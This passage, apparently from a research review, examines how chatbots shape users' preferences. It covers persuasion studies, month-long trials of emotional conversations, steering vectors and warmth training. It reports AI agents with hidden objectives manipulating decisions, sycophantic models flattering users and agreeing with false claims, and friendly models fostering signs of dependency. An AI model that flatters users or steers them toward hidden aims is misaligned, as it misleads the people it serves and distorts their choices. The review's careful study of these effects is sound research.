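Information may not matter as much for what people do. Hackenburg and colleagues had earlier found that conversations full of information are less effective at getting people to take political action. In their later experiment on giving, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. The researchers had instructed the AI to explain what a donation would achieve, but participants also rated it as more empathetic than the canvassers.

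The AI's higher empathy rating could mean that feeling understood helped persuade participants, but they also rated the AI higher on everything else the researchers asked about, including its arguments and how much it taught them. The researchers suggest that high marks on a set of questions about persuasion techniques may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced. If the same is true of the empathy rating, persuasion would raise it, and a correlation between the two would be weak evidence that empathy persuades.

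### Tone and personal details

In *Persuasion in Pixels and Prose*, Genç, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2025) had 344 people talk to a chatbot that used either optimistic or pessimistic language to ask for donations to an animal charity. People who talked to the optimistic version trusted it more, felt closer to it and thought it was kinder and more competent, but they didn't donate more.

This is some of the more direct evidence that a chatbot can become more likeable without changing a preference about something else. But the donation was fictional, so the study measured only what people said they would give. Earlier research that Genç and colleagues review also suggests that distressing appeals can increase donations by making people feel sad or guilty. Perhaps the optimistic chatbot increased donations through closeness, and the pessimistic one increased them about as much through guilt.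 Optimism is also a poor proxy for responsiveness, because a chatbot can be cheerful about an animal shelter while ignoring the person it is talking to.

Personalisation is another way to take account of the person, by giving the model details such as their age, politics or reasons for an opinion. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, it increased persuasion by an average of only 0.43 points. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts this with a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues, in which messages an AI had adapted to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than general ones.

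*Beyond One-Way Influence*, by Jiang, Guo and colleagues, also found that personalisation made a difference. The researchers assigned 266 people to read a statement opposing their view, debate an ordinary chatbot for at least ten minutes, or debate one that knew their background and general opinions. Both chatbots started by taking the opposite side on one of 50 controversial topics. Opinions barely shifted overall, but they shifted more with the personalised chatbot, and people could not accurately judge how much it had influenced them.

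In Susser and colleagues' account of manipulation, it matters whether people can see an influence. It isn't very surprising that people misjudged the shifts here, since a change of a point or less on a rating scale is hard to notice in oneself. The experiment also varied what the chatbot knew about people rather than how it responded to their feelings, and people can feel either understood or spied on when a chatbot mentions their background.

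Two other results from the same study are more relevant to felt understanding. The chatbots moved considerably towards the participants' positions during the debate, and more so when they had personal information. Both sides were most likely to change position after turns in which participants told personal stories. Talking about their own lives may make people more open, or they may tell such stories when they are already reconsidering. Jiang and colleagues didn't assign people to tell stories, so their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

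### Hidden aims and agreeable advice

Political issues suit persuasion by information because there are usually plenty of facts to cite. No number of checkable claims would settle whether Dana should leave Tom. Experiments on personal advice are therefore more relevant to her, and they give less reason to think that chatbots influence people mainly by supplying facts.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) reports an experiment in which AI agents with hidden objectives shifted people's ratings of the options in financial and emotional decisions. Some agents had only a hidden objective, while others were also given established psychological strategies. The agents without these strategies were nearly as effective as those with them. Removing recognised persuasion techniques from a chatbot might therefore do very little to reduce its influence if it still has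 an objective that favours one outcome.

People were more susceptible in the financial decisions than in the emotional ones. The researchers suggest that people may trust an AI's advice too much when the question involves numbers, because it seems objective. That would be trust in the AI's competence, which needn't come from feeling understood. But the experiment compared agents with different aims and techniques, not responsive and unresponsive agents with the same aim, so it can't show how much responsiveness contributed.

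The clearest evidence that a pleasing reply can change what someone wants comes from research on sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering people at the expense of accuracy or their interests. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people who received sycophantic advice about a conflict with someone became less willing to take steps to repair it than people advised by a less agreeable model. They also rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the model more and said they were more likely to use it again.

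The same advice therefore affected both kinds of preference, increasing people's wish to return to the AI and reducing their wish to make up with the other person. Both measures are stated intentions, and some people who said they wouldn't apologise may have done so later. Still, willingness to repair a quarrel is closer to what Dana was deciding than an opinion about immigration is.

Sycophancy and emotional responsiveness overlap, but they are different. Telling Dana that she is right to be hurt might make her feel accepted, which is part of feeling understood, but it also implies that Tom was at fault. If she believes that, she has less reason to make up with him, however understood she feels. A chatbot could instead tell her that the evening sounds painful without saying who was at fault. The comparison between agreeable and less agreeable advice doesn't show that such a reply would reduce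 anyone's wish to repair a relationship.

In an exploratory analysis, the sycophantic replies were significantly less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view. This omission may matter as much as what the model approved. It is similar to the selective listening that Miller worried about in counselling.

The researchers offer this narrower focus as one possible explanation, but they didn't vary it separately from agreement. If it is the main explanation, a developer could try to reduce the effect by having the chatbot bring up the other person's side, without making its replies colder. But users might then feel less supported and be less likely to return.

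## Trials of emotional conversation with AI, from five minutes to a month

People who feel understood by a chatbot may want to confide in it again, perhaps instead of in a friend. Few persuasion experiments measure this preference for the AI itself, because they end once the participant has rated a policy or given money away. Two recent sets of trials measure it. In one, researchers had people talk to a human or an AI for five minutes, and also analysed a month of daily conversations with ChatGPT. In the other, researchers varied how much an AI behaved like a friend and tracked its users for four weeks.

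### Five minutes with a human or an AI

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 851 and 850 people in the United States. Participants recalled an emotional experience from the past month and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or another participant. The researchers then assigned each person one or the other at random, regardless of their choice, and told them which they had. Each pair chatted by text for five minutes. The AI (GPT-4o in one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 in the other) and the human listeners had the same instructions to be supportive and empathetic.

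Afterwards, participants chose whether they would talk to a human stranger or an AI companion the next time something significant happened. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1% chose AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The gap appeared whether people had originally wanted an AI or a human.

Shi and colleagues conclude that talking to an AI makes people more willing to choose one again. But the gap alone doesn't show which group moved. Adding up the group sizes they report gives the share who had wanted an AI beforehand:

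| Partner in the chat | Wanted AI before | Chose AI for next time |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| Human | 62.2% | 45.5% |

People who talked to the AI changed their answers by only 2 points overall, while people who talked to a human moved about 17 points towards humans. The wording of the human option also changed, from "another participant" to "a human stranger", but if this had any effect, it should have made the human option less attractive the second time. Five minutes with an AI therefore had a large effect on preferences compared with talking to a human, but a small one compared with people's own earlier answers. Neither experiment included a group that had no conversation, which would have shown how much answers drift anyway.

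The participants' ratings help to explain this. People who talked to a human found their partner 1.23 points less judgmental than they had expected on a 7-point scale, but no more supportive. People who talked to the AI found it 1.07 points more supportive than expected and 0.52 points less judgmental. The support scale asks whether people felt heard, validated and understood, so it is close to a measure of felt understanding. By that measure, people who talked to the AI felt more understood than they had expected, though their choices barely changed, while those who talked to a human changed their choices a lot without feeling more understood than expected.

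That is a little surprising, because before the chat, how much support people expected best predicted which partner they chose. One reason may be that two-thirds of the AI group had already chosen AI, and a choice between two options wouldn't show if they now preferred it more strongly. Or perhaps fear of being judged had kept many people away from human strangers, and five minutes with a friendly one reduced that fear.

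The experiments also show that people's preferences can affect how understood they feel, as well as the reverse. People who had wanted an AI and got one rated its empathy 0.72 points higher than similar people rated a human listener. People who had wanted a human and got an AI rated its empathy no higher than others rated the human listeners. Yet a language model graded the AI's replies as equally empathetic in both groups. If people who already want an AI feel better understood by it, a correlation between feeling understood and wanting to return will partly reflect their initial preference.

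The experiments have practical weaknesses. In the GPT-4o experiment, a technical error sent a batch of 50 people to the AI, and the researchers had to discard 34 of them at random and recruit others for the human condition. Anyone who waited more than three minutes for a human partner got the AI instead. The researchers also excluded more of the human conversations than the AI ones, because partners dropped out, had technical problems or sent too few messages, though they report that including everyone who had a conversation didn't substantially change the results. The human listeners were amateurs who typed about 15 words per message, compared with the AI's 57, and a friend or therapist might have done much better.

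### Correcting a low estimate

Suppose Dana expects a chatbot to be cold, tries it, finds it kind, and decides to use it next time. She may want the same thing from a listener as before, kindness without judgment, and have only raised her estimate of how well a chatbot provides it. This still counts as preference shaping, but it works through a belief, as with the man who learned about the rents.

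Shi and colleagues' results fit this account well. On average, participants expected a human to be more supportive than an AI. Those who had wanted a human but got the AI raised their rating of its support to the level that people who had wanted an AI expected from the start.

This is a correction only if the new estimate is right. Dana is the best judge of how those five minutes felt, but she can't tell from them how it would feel to take her troubles to a chatbot for a year, or what she would miss by not taking them to her sister.

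Researchers could test how much of the shift comes from better information by adding a group that doesn't chat but reads an accurate summary of how supported earlier participants felt. If that group's choices shifted as much as those of people who talked to the AI, information would probably be enough to explain the effect. If the people who talked to the AI shifted more, something about the experience must have added to the effect.

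### A month of daily conversations

Because choices made seconds after a chat may not last, Shi and colleagues also analysed a 28-day trial run by researchers from MIT and OpenAI. In it, 981 people used ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss a personal topic each day, an impersonal topic each day, or whatever they liked. They also varied whether people typed or talked to one of two AI voices.

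At the beginning and end, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. The options were a chatbot, a human online, a human in person and no preference, and participants could tick more than one.

| Topics | Chose a chatbot, start → end | Chose a human, start → end |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
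| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

Adjusted for starting preferences, the odds of choosing a chatbot at the end were about three times as high in the personal group as in the impersonal group, and 2.25 times as high in the open-ended group. The odds of choosing a human were 44% lower in the personal group than in the impersonal group. The open-ended group moved away from humans less than the personal group did, and its shift was not statistically distinguishable from the impersonal group's.

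So using ChatGPT every day for a month didn't by itself make people want to confide in it, but using it for personal conversations did. Since the topics were assigned at random, this is stronger evidence than a survey of users. It also addresses a limitation of the five-minute experiments, because "a human" here could mean a friend or a partner rather than a stranger, and most people still chose a human. At least 15% of the personal group must have ticked both a human and a chatbot at the end, so for some of them the chatbot was an addition rather than a replacement.

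However, the groups differed at the start. About 32% of the personal group already chose a chatbot, compared with 20% of the impersonal group, a gap that chance would rarely produce if the groups were of roughly equal size. Dropout may be the cause. The researchers enrolled 2,539 people but analyzed only the 981 who completed the surveys and kept up with the daily tasks. People who dislike confiding in software may have been more likely to quit when told to do it every day, which would leave the personal group with more people who were open to the idea. Adjusting for participants' first answers may not fully remove the problem, since people who are open to the idea may also be easier to win over.

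The size of the shift also doesn't closely match how much emotional support people received. A language model classified 43% of conversations in the personal group as emotional support, but only about 10% in the open-ended group. Yet the wish to confide in a chatbot rose by 9.5 points in the open-ended group, almost as much as the 11.6 points in the personal group. Perhaps a few such conversations are enough to show people what the chatbot can do, and more add little. Or perhaps a supportive conversation has more effect when someone has chosen to have it, which would fit the ratings in the five-minute experiments.

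### Validation, empathy and what users say first

To find out which parts of the conversations mattered, Shi and colleagues used language models to count 13 kinds of behaviour, six by the chatbot and seven by the user. They estimated how well each predicted participants' final choices, adjusting for their first choices, their topic and whether they used text or voice. An odds ratio above 1 means that people whose conversations contained more of the behaviour were more likely to make the choice. Each odds ratio is for an increase of one standard deviation in the behaviour, a measure of how much people differ.

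| Behaviour | Odds ratio for choosing a chatbot |
|---|---|
| Chatbot validates the user's feelings | 1.98 |
| Chatbot expresses affection | 1.80 |
| Chatbot expresses empathy | 1.79 |
| User shares problems | 1.91 |
| User seeks support | 1.85 |
| User discloses feelings | 1.80 |

An odds ratio of 1.98 raises a 30% chance of choosing a chatbot to about 46%. Empathy from the chatbot was also the strongest predictor of not choosing a human, with an odds ratio of 0.55.

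The researchers assigned the topics but not how empathetic the chatbot was, so these figures don't establish that validation and empathy shift preferences, although Shi and colleagues lean towards that reading. A chatbot validates feelings mainly when a user has expressed some, and a user who has begun to prefer the chatbot will probably express more of them, so a growing preference could produce the validation. The users' own behaviour predicts their choices about as well as the chatbot's does, as we would expect if both mostly measure how emotional the conversations were. The researchers also tested each behaviour in a separate analysis, so the odds ratios overlap and can't be multiplied together.

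Participants reported all these preferences in questionnaires and may not act on them. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best available check. It analysed four other outcomes of the same trial: loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use of AI. It found no significant effect of topic or voice on any of them, so the group whose preferences shifted most didn't end the month detectably lonelier, less sociable or more dependent on AI than the others.

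These outcomes are self-reports too, and a month may be too short for a changed preference to affect someone's social life. But they are a reason not to take the shift towards chatbots as a sign that people had started withdrawing from their friends. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) also found no significant effect on people's social health or relationships after 21 days with a companion chatbot. Participants with a stronger desire for social connection were more inclined to see the chatbot as humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported that it affected their relationships more.

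Fang and colleagues found that people who chose to use ChatGPT more had consistently worse outcomes, whatever their group. But nobody assigned them to use it more, and a person having a bad month has more reason to talk to a chatbot. Usage logs from deployed products have the same problem.

### Five strengths of friendliness

The OpenAI trial varied what people talked about but didn't directly control how warmly the chatbot replied. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did control this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, using a steering vector. A steering vector is a direction added to a language model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, to change its behaviour.

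The researchers had language models write thousands of pairs of replies to the same messages. One reply in each pair tried to build a relationship with the user, and the other stayed formal and distant. They then trained a vector that made relationship-building replies more likely when added to Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model from Meta, and less likely when subtracted. A multiplier, λ, sets the vector's strength. The model behaves normally at λ = 0, is very friendly at +1, and is cold at −1.

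Written instructions would have been a simpler way to make a model friendly, but users can undo them by asking the model to act differently. In the researchers' tests, such requests moved instructed models by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking, but moved models with a strong steering vector by less than 0.25 points. During a month-long trial, participants who disliked their version of an instructed model could talk it into acting like another version.

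The main trial recruited 2,028 British adults, of whom 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 finished the trial. They talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five strengths (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), to emotional topics or debates about UK policy, and to a model with or without a memory of earlier conversations. Dropout did not differ between groups, so the comparisons are probably more trustworthy than those in the OpenAI trial.

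The first column of figures in the table compares the two friendly versions with the two cold ones, and the second compares emotional with political topics. All outcomes are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Friendly minus cold | Emotional minus political |
|---|---|---|
| Felt understanding | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 | +8.6 |
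| Comfort in disclosing personal matters | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 | +0.6 (not significant) |
| How helpful the AI was | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |
| AI seen as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |

The measure of felt understanding combines how much people felt connected to the AI, felt it was aware of their thoughts and feelings, and felt it really understood them. People who used a friendly version also agreed more strongly, by 6.0 points, that they felt sad when the week's conversations ended, a feeling Kirk and colleagues call separation distress.

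A friendlier model made people feel better understood and want more AI companionship. They didn't find it more helpful, so better help doesn't seem to explain the extra demand. Memory made little difference to most outcomes, although people clearly noticed whether the model had it. Even the friendly versions without memory seemed more personalised than the cold ones.

### Did felt understanding create the demand?

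In the earlier invented example, each point of felt understanding raised a preference by 0.3. The trial makes it possible to work out a similar number from real data, on the assumption that friendliness increases the wish for companionship only by making people feel understood:

5.8 / 10.3 ≈ 0.6.

The same calculation for emotional topics gives

7.5 / 3.5 ≈ 2.1.

If the effect came only through feeling understood, and in the same way in both cases, the two results should be about equal, but they differ almost fourfold. The estimates have wide margins of error, but several would have to be far off, each in a particular direction, to explain the difference. So talking about emotional matters seems to make people want AI companionship for some reason besides feeling understood.

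One obvious possible explanation is that people had underestimated the model as a companion and corrected that estimate. People who spent the month debating policy never found out what it was like to discuss a breakup with the model, so they had less reason to revise their opinion. The impersonal group in the OpenAI trial was in the same position and showed no shift. Getting used to disclosing things may also matter, since the gap in comfort with disclosure between emotional and political topics more than doubled over the four weeks.

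The figure of 0.6 for friendliness isn't reliable either, because the steering vector changes many traits at once. Kirk and colleagues trained it to bring out humour, personality, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, disclosures about the model itself and signs of commitment to the user. None of these is the same as grasping what someone said. Some may create attachment without making anyone feel understood, in which case 0.6 overstates the effect of felt understanding. Others may put people off, so the figure could also be too low.

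The vector also made the model more sycophantic. Its score on a standard sycophancy test rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5, though the trial used a somewhat narrower range of λ. Training for warmth can also make a model more sycophantic. The experiment on advice about quarrels suggested that agreement alone can make people want to return to a model.

After four weeks, people with a friendly version also thought it 4.9 points more likely that AI systems are really conscious, though most still doubted it. Someone who suspects that a chatbot has feelings may be sad to leave it partly out of concern for the chatbot. That sadness would depend on a belief about the chatbot rather than on feeling understood, and could fade if the belief did.

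### The middle of the range

Appeal, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1, so more friendliness didn't always produce more attachment. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people can feel at a robot that looks almost human. A model that claims to have had a childhood may strike people as odd or dishonest.

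On this curve, felt understanding and attachment rose and fell together across the range of strengths, so a developer can't use this setting to make people feel understood without also making them attached. A setting that controlled fewer traits might separate the two.

The researchers also scored 100 models from 2023 to 2025 and found that newer ones were friendlier. The median model released in 2025 behaved like the experimental model at about λ = 0.28, which is between the default and the strength that produced the most attachment. A company could get close to that point without aiming at attachment, by comparing several versions and keeping the one users liked best.

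### Liking less and wanting more

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but a smoker can keep craving cigarettes he no longer enjoys much. Kirk and colleagues wanted to know whether something similar happens with a friendly AI.

In the first session, people found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because the friendly versions had become a little less engaging and the cold ones a little more so. A developer who judges a model by ratings of single conversations will therefore overestimate how much people will like its friendliness later. Users make the same mistake if they decide after five minutes that they have found an ideal confidant.

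Felt understanding also declined, by 1.7 points a week on average, while separation distress rose by 1.9 points a week. Both changed faster with friendlier versions of the model. Overall, people who had a friendlier version felt more understood and were sadder to part from it.

Across versions, a score 10.3 points higher on felt understanding came with a score 6.0 points higher on distress, or about 0.6 points of distress for each point of felt understanding. If the same ratio held over time, the drop of about 5 points in felt understanding between the first week and the fourth should have lowered distress by about 3. Instead, distress rose by nearly 6, so by this rough calculation something other than feeling understood must have added almost 9 points.

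The rise in sadness may mean that people came to want the conversations more, as Kirk and colleagues suspect, but it may also reflect the end of the study. The researchers asked participants whether they felt sad that the week's conversations were finished. For the first three weeks, more conversations followed on Monday. The researchers note that most of the rise came in the last week, when there were none to come. Anyone may feel a little sad when a month-long routine ends, particularly a paid one.

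The trial did include one measure of behaviour, whether participants chose to say goodbye to the AI at the end or finish immediately. They earned a fixed amount, so staying took extra time for no extra money. About 44% said goodbye, and they reported more separation distress than those who left (65.6 points compared with 35.9). In a separate study, 1,506 people from the same pool had only one session with the AI, and their odds of saying goodbye were about half as high. People weren't randomly assigned to the two studies, so this comparison is weaker than those within the trial. Participants weren't significantly more likely to say goodbye to friendly versions as a group than to cold ones, partly because many also said goodbye to the coldest. Some may have done so out of curiosity or politeness.

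In the single-session study, people who had talked to a friendly version of the AI wanted future AI companionship no more a month later than those who had talked to a cold one. The shift that Shi and colleagues found after five minutes may therefore fade if people don't keep talking to an AI. However, Kirk and colleagues compared versions of an AI with each other, not with a human listener.

### The "dependency" profile

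Averages can hide different kinds of people, so Kirk and colleagues estimated a trend for each participant. They took liking from the daily ratings of how likeable and engaging the AI was, and wanting from the weekly ratings of separation distress. They then sorted people by whether each trend went up or down:

| Liking | Wanting | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | 45.2% |
| Down | Down | 18.1% |
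| Up | Down | 13.8% |
| Down | Up | 23.0% |

They describe the last group as showing signals of dependency. They estimate that one more person fell into this group for every 23 who had a friendly version instead of a cold one, or about 4 in every 100. The estimate was the same for emotional topics compared with political ones. For people who had both a friendly version and emotional topics, compared with people who had neither, it was one more for every 11, or about 9 in every 100.

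"Dependency" is a strong word for this pattern. The sorting uses only the direction of each trend, so someone whose liking slipped slightly and who felt slightly sadder in the last week is grouped with someone who couldn't bear to stop. Friendly versions also started with higher ratings, so they had further to fall, and people still found them more engaging than the cold ones at the end. A person in this group may like the AI less than in the first week but still like it quite a lot.

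The statistics are also weaker than they look. Kirk and colleagues used one-sided tests, which can detect only whether friendliness increases the pattern, not whether it reduces it. The p-values were 0.025 for friendliness, about 0.015 for emotional topics and 0.002 for the combination. Two-sided tests would roughly double these to 0.05, 0.03 and 0.004. Only the result for the combination is clearly convincing, though it is the one closest to how people use companion apps.

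Wanting something more while enjoying it less would matter less if it did people good. After four weeks, the friendly versions had no detectable effect on emotional health (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations) or social health (0.04). They improved people's mood right after a conversation by 2.5 points more than the cold versions did, but this benefit shrank over the month. People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics, but the emotional conversations probably didn't harm them. Compared with the single-session group, the politics group had improved a little and the emotional group had stayed about the same.

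### An experiment that would isolate felt understanding

Neither trial isolated the effect of feeling understood. To do that, an experiment would need chatbots that differ in how well they grasp what a person says and in as little else as possible. For example, a woman might say that her father is ill and that she is the only one of her siblings who visits him. One chatbot might respond to her being the only one who visits, while another might reply, just as warmly and at the same length, that this must be a very hard time. Neither would flatter her, give advice, claim to have feelings or favour one side of a decision.

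Even then, the more specific reply might affect her in some other way, for example by making her think harder about her siblings. The researchers would therefore need a second way of raising felt understanding that leaves the replies alone. The results of Shi and colleagues suggest one. Participants could choose between two listeners with different names, both running the same chatbot, and a random half would get the one they had picked. If getting one's choice makes people feel better understood, the two halves would differ in felt understanding while receiving equally good replies. (Missing out on one's choice might also annoy people, so this method has its own flaw.)

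The test is then whether both methods give the same result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that specific replies raise felt understanding by 8 points and the wish to return by 4, while getting one's choice raises them by 6 and 3. Both methods raise the wish to return by half a point for each point of felt understanding, so it would be reasonable to conclude that felt understanding is responsible. If getting one's choice raised felt understanding by 6 points but didn't change the wish to return, the specific replies must have increased that wish in some other way. If neither method changed the wish to return, people could feel better understood without wanting the AI more.

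The design would also address doubts about the existing trials. Before the first conversation, every participant would read how people had rated the chatbot after a month, so that fewer would start by underestimating it. Access would end at random after two, three or four weeks, which would separate growing attachment from sadness at the end of a study. One group would have no chatbot. A few weeks after access ended, participants would make a choice with consequences, such as whether to spend half an hour with the chatbot or with a trained human listener.

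The same experiment could measure other preferences, by asking the woman at the beginning and end how much she wants her siblings in her life. Kirk and colleagues collected some similar data, which they are reporting separately. Each week their participants discussed moral dilemmas with the AI, and also whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity. The main obstacle is the number of participants needed. Around 1,800 people finished their trial, which was enough to estimate the effect of friendliness on the wish for companionship only to within about 2.6 points either way. A design with more groups and smaller differences between the chatbots would need several times as many people.

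## Experiments that train models to be warm

When Kirk and colleagues made Llama friendlier with a steering vector, it also became more sycophantic. Their vector changed many traits, so the sycophancy may have come from something other than warmth. Other researchers have tried to change warmth more selectively, by training models on warmer text or by adjusting their activations, and then checked what else changed. They mostly tested what the models wrote rather than how it affected readers, so their results are only indirect evidence about users' preferences.

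### Warmer versions of the same answers

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took 3,667 ChatGPT replies from real conversations. They had GPT-4o rewrite each reply with more empathy, validation and informal wording, and told it to keep the meaning and facts exactly the same. They then used the rewrites to fine-tune (further train) five models: two sizes of Llama, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o.

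A model that learned only the style should have answered factual questions as well as before. Instead, the warm models made more mistakes on all four tests:

| Test | Extra wrong answers, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Medical questions (MedQA) | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories (Disinfo) | 5.4 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 4.9 |

The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the test. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, a relative increase of about 60%. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is above this average and presumably describes particular models and conditions.

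The researchers also added personal remarks to the questions. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user sounded sad and shrank to 5.2 points when the user deferred to the model. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. In another version, the user suggested a wrong answer, such as London for the capital of France. The gap was then 11 points, or 12.1 if the user also expressed an emotion, compared with about 7 on questions with neither. So the warm models were least reliable with people who were upset and mistaken, and upset people are presumably among those who most want to feel understood.

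### Was warmth responsible?

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to the style it teaches, so Ibrahim and colleagues gave the models standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. The warm models did about as well as the originals, except that the smaller Llama lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, but adjusting for length reduced the warm models' extra errors only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

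As a more direct check, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a blunt, unemotional style. These cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The cold models consistently made fewer errors than the warm models, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the conditions.

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) replies that isolating warmth also requires a neutral version, trained on the same conversations in no particular tone. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that training on these conversations adds 4 points of error whatever the tone, and that a cold style removes 4. The cold model would then show no added error, and only 3 of the warm model's 7 extra points would come from its warmth. Some cold models did improve on the originals,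 so coldness may well affect accuracy by itself. The difference between warm and cold training still stands, but the objection makes it uncertain how much error warmth itself adds.

Ibrahim and colleagues also told three of the original models to be warm, without any further training. Accuracy often fell, though less and less consistently than after fine-tuning. The largest drops were 14 points for Qwen and 12 for the larger Llama, both with users who held false beliefs.

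All of these models date from 2024. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in longer conversations, and examined whether reducing sycophancy makes models colder. With an ordinary prompt, the models were often sycophantic but rarely cold. A prompt that told them to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight, but it also made seven significantly more likely to withhold validation that the user's situation warranted. About half of these new failures were severe. In a smaller test with four models, even an accuracy prompt that explicitly allowed warmth had this effect on two.

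A developer can therefore reduce a current model's sycophancy by adding a sentence or two to its prompt, but this may make some users feel less understood. This doesn't prove that sycophancy and making users feel understood are inseparable. Prompting is a crude way to change a model's behavior, and neither of the two main prompts asked the models to judge when validation was appropriate.

### From wrong answers to changed wants

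Ibrahim and colleagues measured accuracy and agreement, not users' preferences. A wrong answer can change a preference by changing a belief. For instance, a sad man might tell a warm model that he thinks his medicine is making him worse. If the model wrongly agrees, he may want to stop taking it. But he might ignore the reply or ask his doctor, and the experiment can't show how often each would happen.

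A model can also change what someone wants without making a factual error. Dana's chatbot called Tom's jokes humiliating, which no reference book could disprove. Ibrahim and colleagues chose tests with clear right answers, but they also report early evidence from personal-advice scenarios, which are closer to Dana's situation. In those scenarios, warm models affirmed users more when they shouldn't have.

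In the earlier experiment on quarrels, sycophantic advice made people less willing to repair a relationship. Together, the two results suggest that training a model to be warm could make its advice more one-sided, and so make users less willing to make up with someone. This seems plausible, but each experiment tested only one step. To test the whole sequence, researchers could give people in real disputes advice from warm, neutral and cold versions of one model, then measure how understood they felt and what they wanted to do.

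### Agreement and praise inside the model

Training a model to use warmer wording can make it agree with false claims, even when the training examples keep the facts the same. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that this happens because people who write warmly often avoid contradicting each other, so models learn both habits together from human text. If so, an engineer would want to know whether the model still represents the two habits separately.

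*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) studies three behaviours: agreeing with a user's false claim when the model knows better, agreeing with a true claim, and praising the user. For each behaviour, the researchers averaged the model's activations over examples with it and over examples without it, and took the difference between the two averages as the behaviour's direction. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are at right angles.

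In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for agreeing with false claims and agreeing with true ones were almost identical, with a similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat in later layers. The model seems to represent agreement first, and only later whether the claim deserves it. The direction for praise stayed nearly at right angles to both, with a similarity below 0.2 throughout.

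Two directions can differ without the model using them separately, so the researchers also added each direction to the activations and watched the replies. The table gives average changes in percentage points across the models' layers:

| Model | Direction added | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 30B | False agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
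| Qwen 4B | False agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen 4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama 8B | False agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama 8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

In these models, an engineer can reduce agreement with falsehoods without much affecting agreement with truths or the amount of praise. These tests used simple sums and facts. On the harder questions in TruthfulQA, an adjustment aimed at false agreement still changed it 4.5 times as much as it changed any other behaviour.

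Vennemeyer and colleagues did not study warmth or emotional validation. Telling Dana that she is brilliant and telling her that her evening sounds painful may both please her, but finding a separate direction for praise does not show that validation has one too. True and false agreement are also hard to define when the claim is that she should leave Tom.

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) comes closer to her case by comparing sycophancy about facts with sycophancy about opinions. In the paper's conversations, a model first corrected a false claim or stayed neutral on an opinion, and the user then pushed back. The directions for giving in on facts and on opinions had a similarity of 0.84 in Gemma 12B but −0.11 in Llama 8B.

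Stopping Llama from agreeing with false facts might therefore do much less to stop it from taking the user's side on an opinion. But the separation also let the researchers steer the two kinds of sycophancy independently in Llama, which reduced opinion sycophancy to 7%, compared with 14% when they used a single combined direction. Whether the two behaviours can be separated seems to depend on the model.

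### Raising warmth while lowering sycophancy

In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tried to separate warmth from sycophancy. They imagined an AI therapist that is considerate of its patients but doesn't blindly agree with them. Most of their work, including this test, used Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023.

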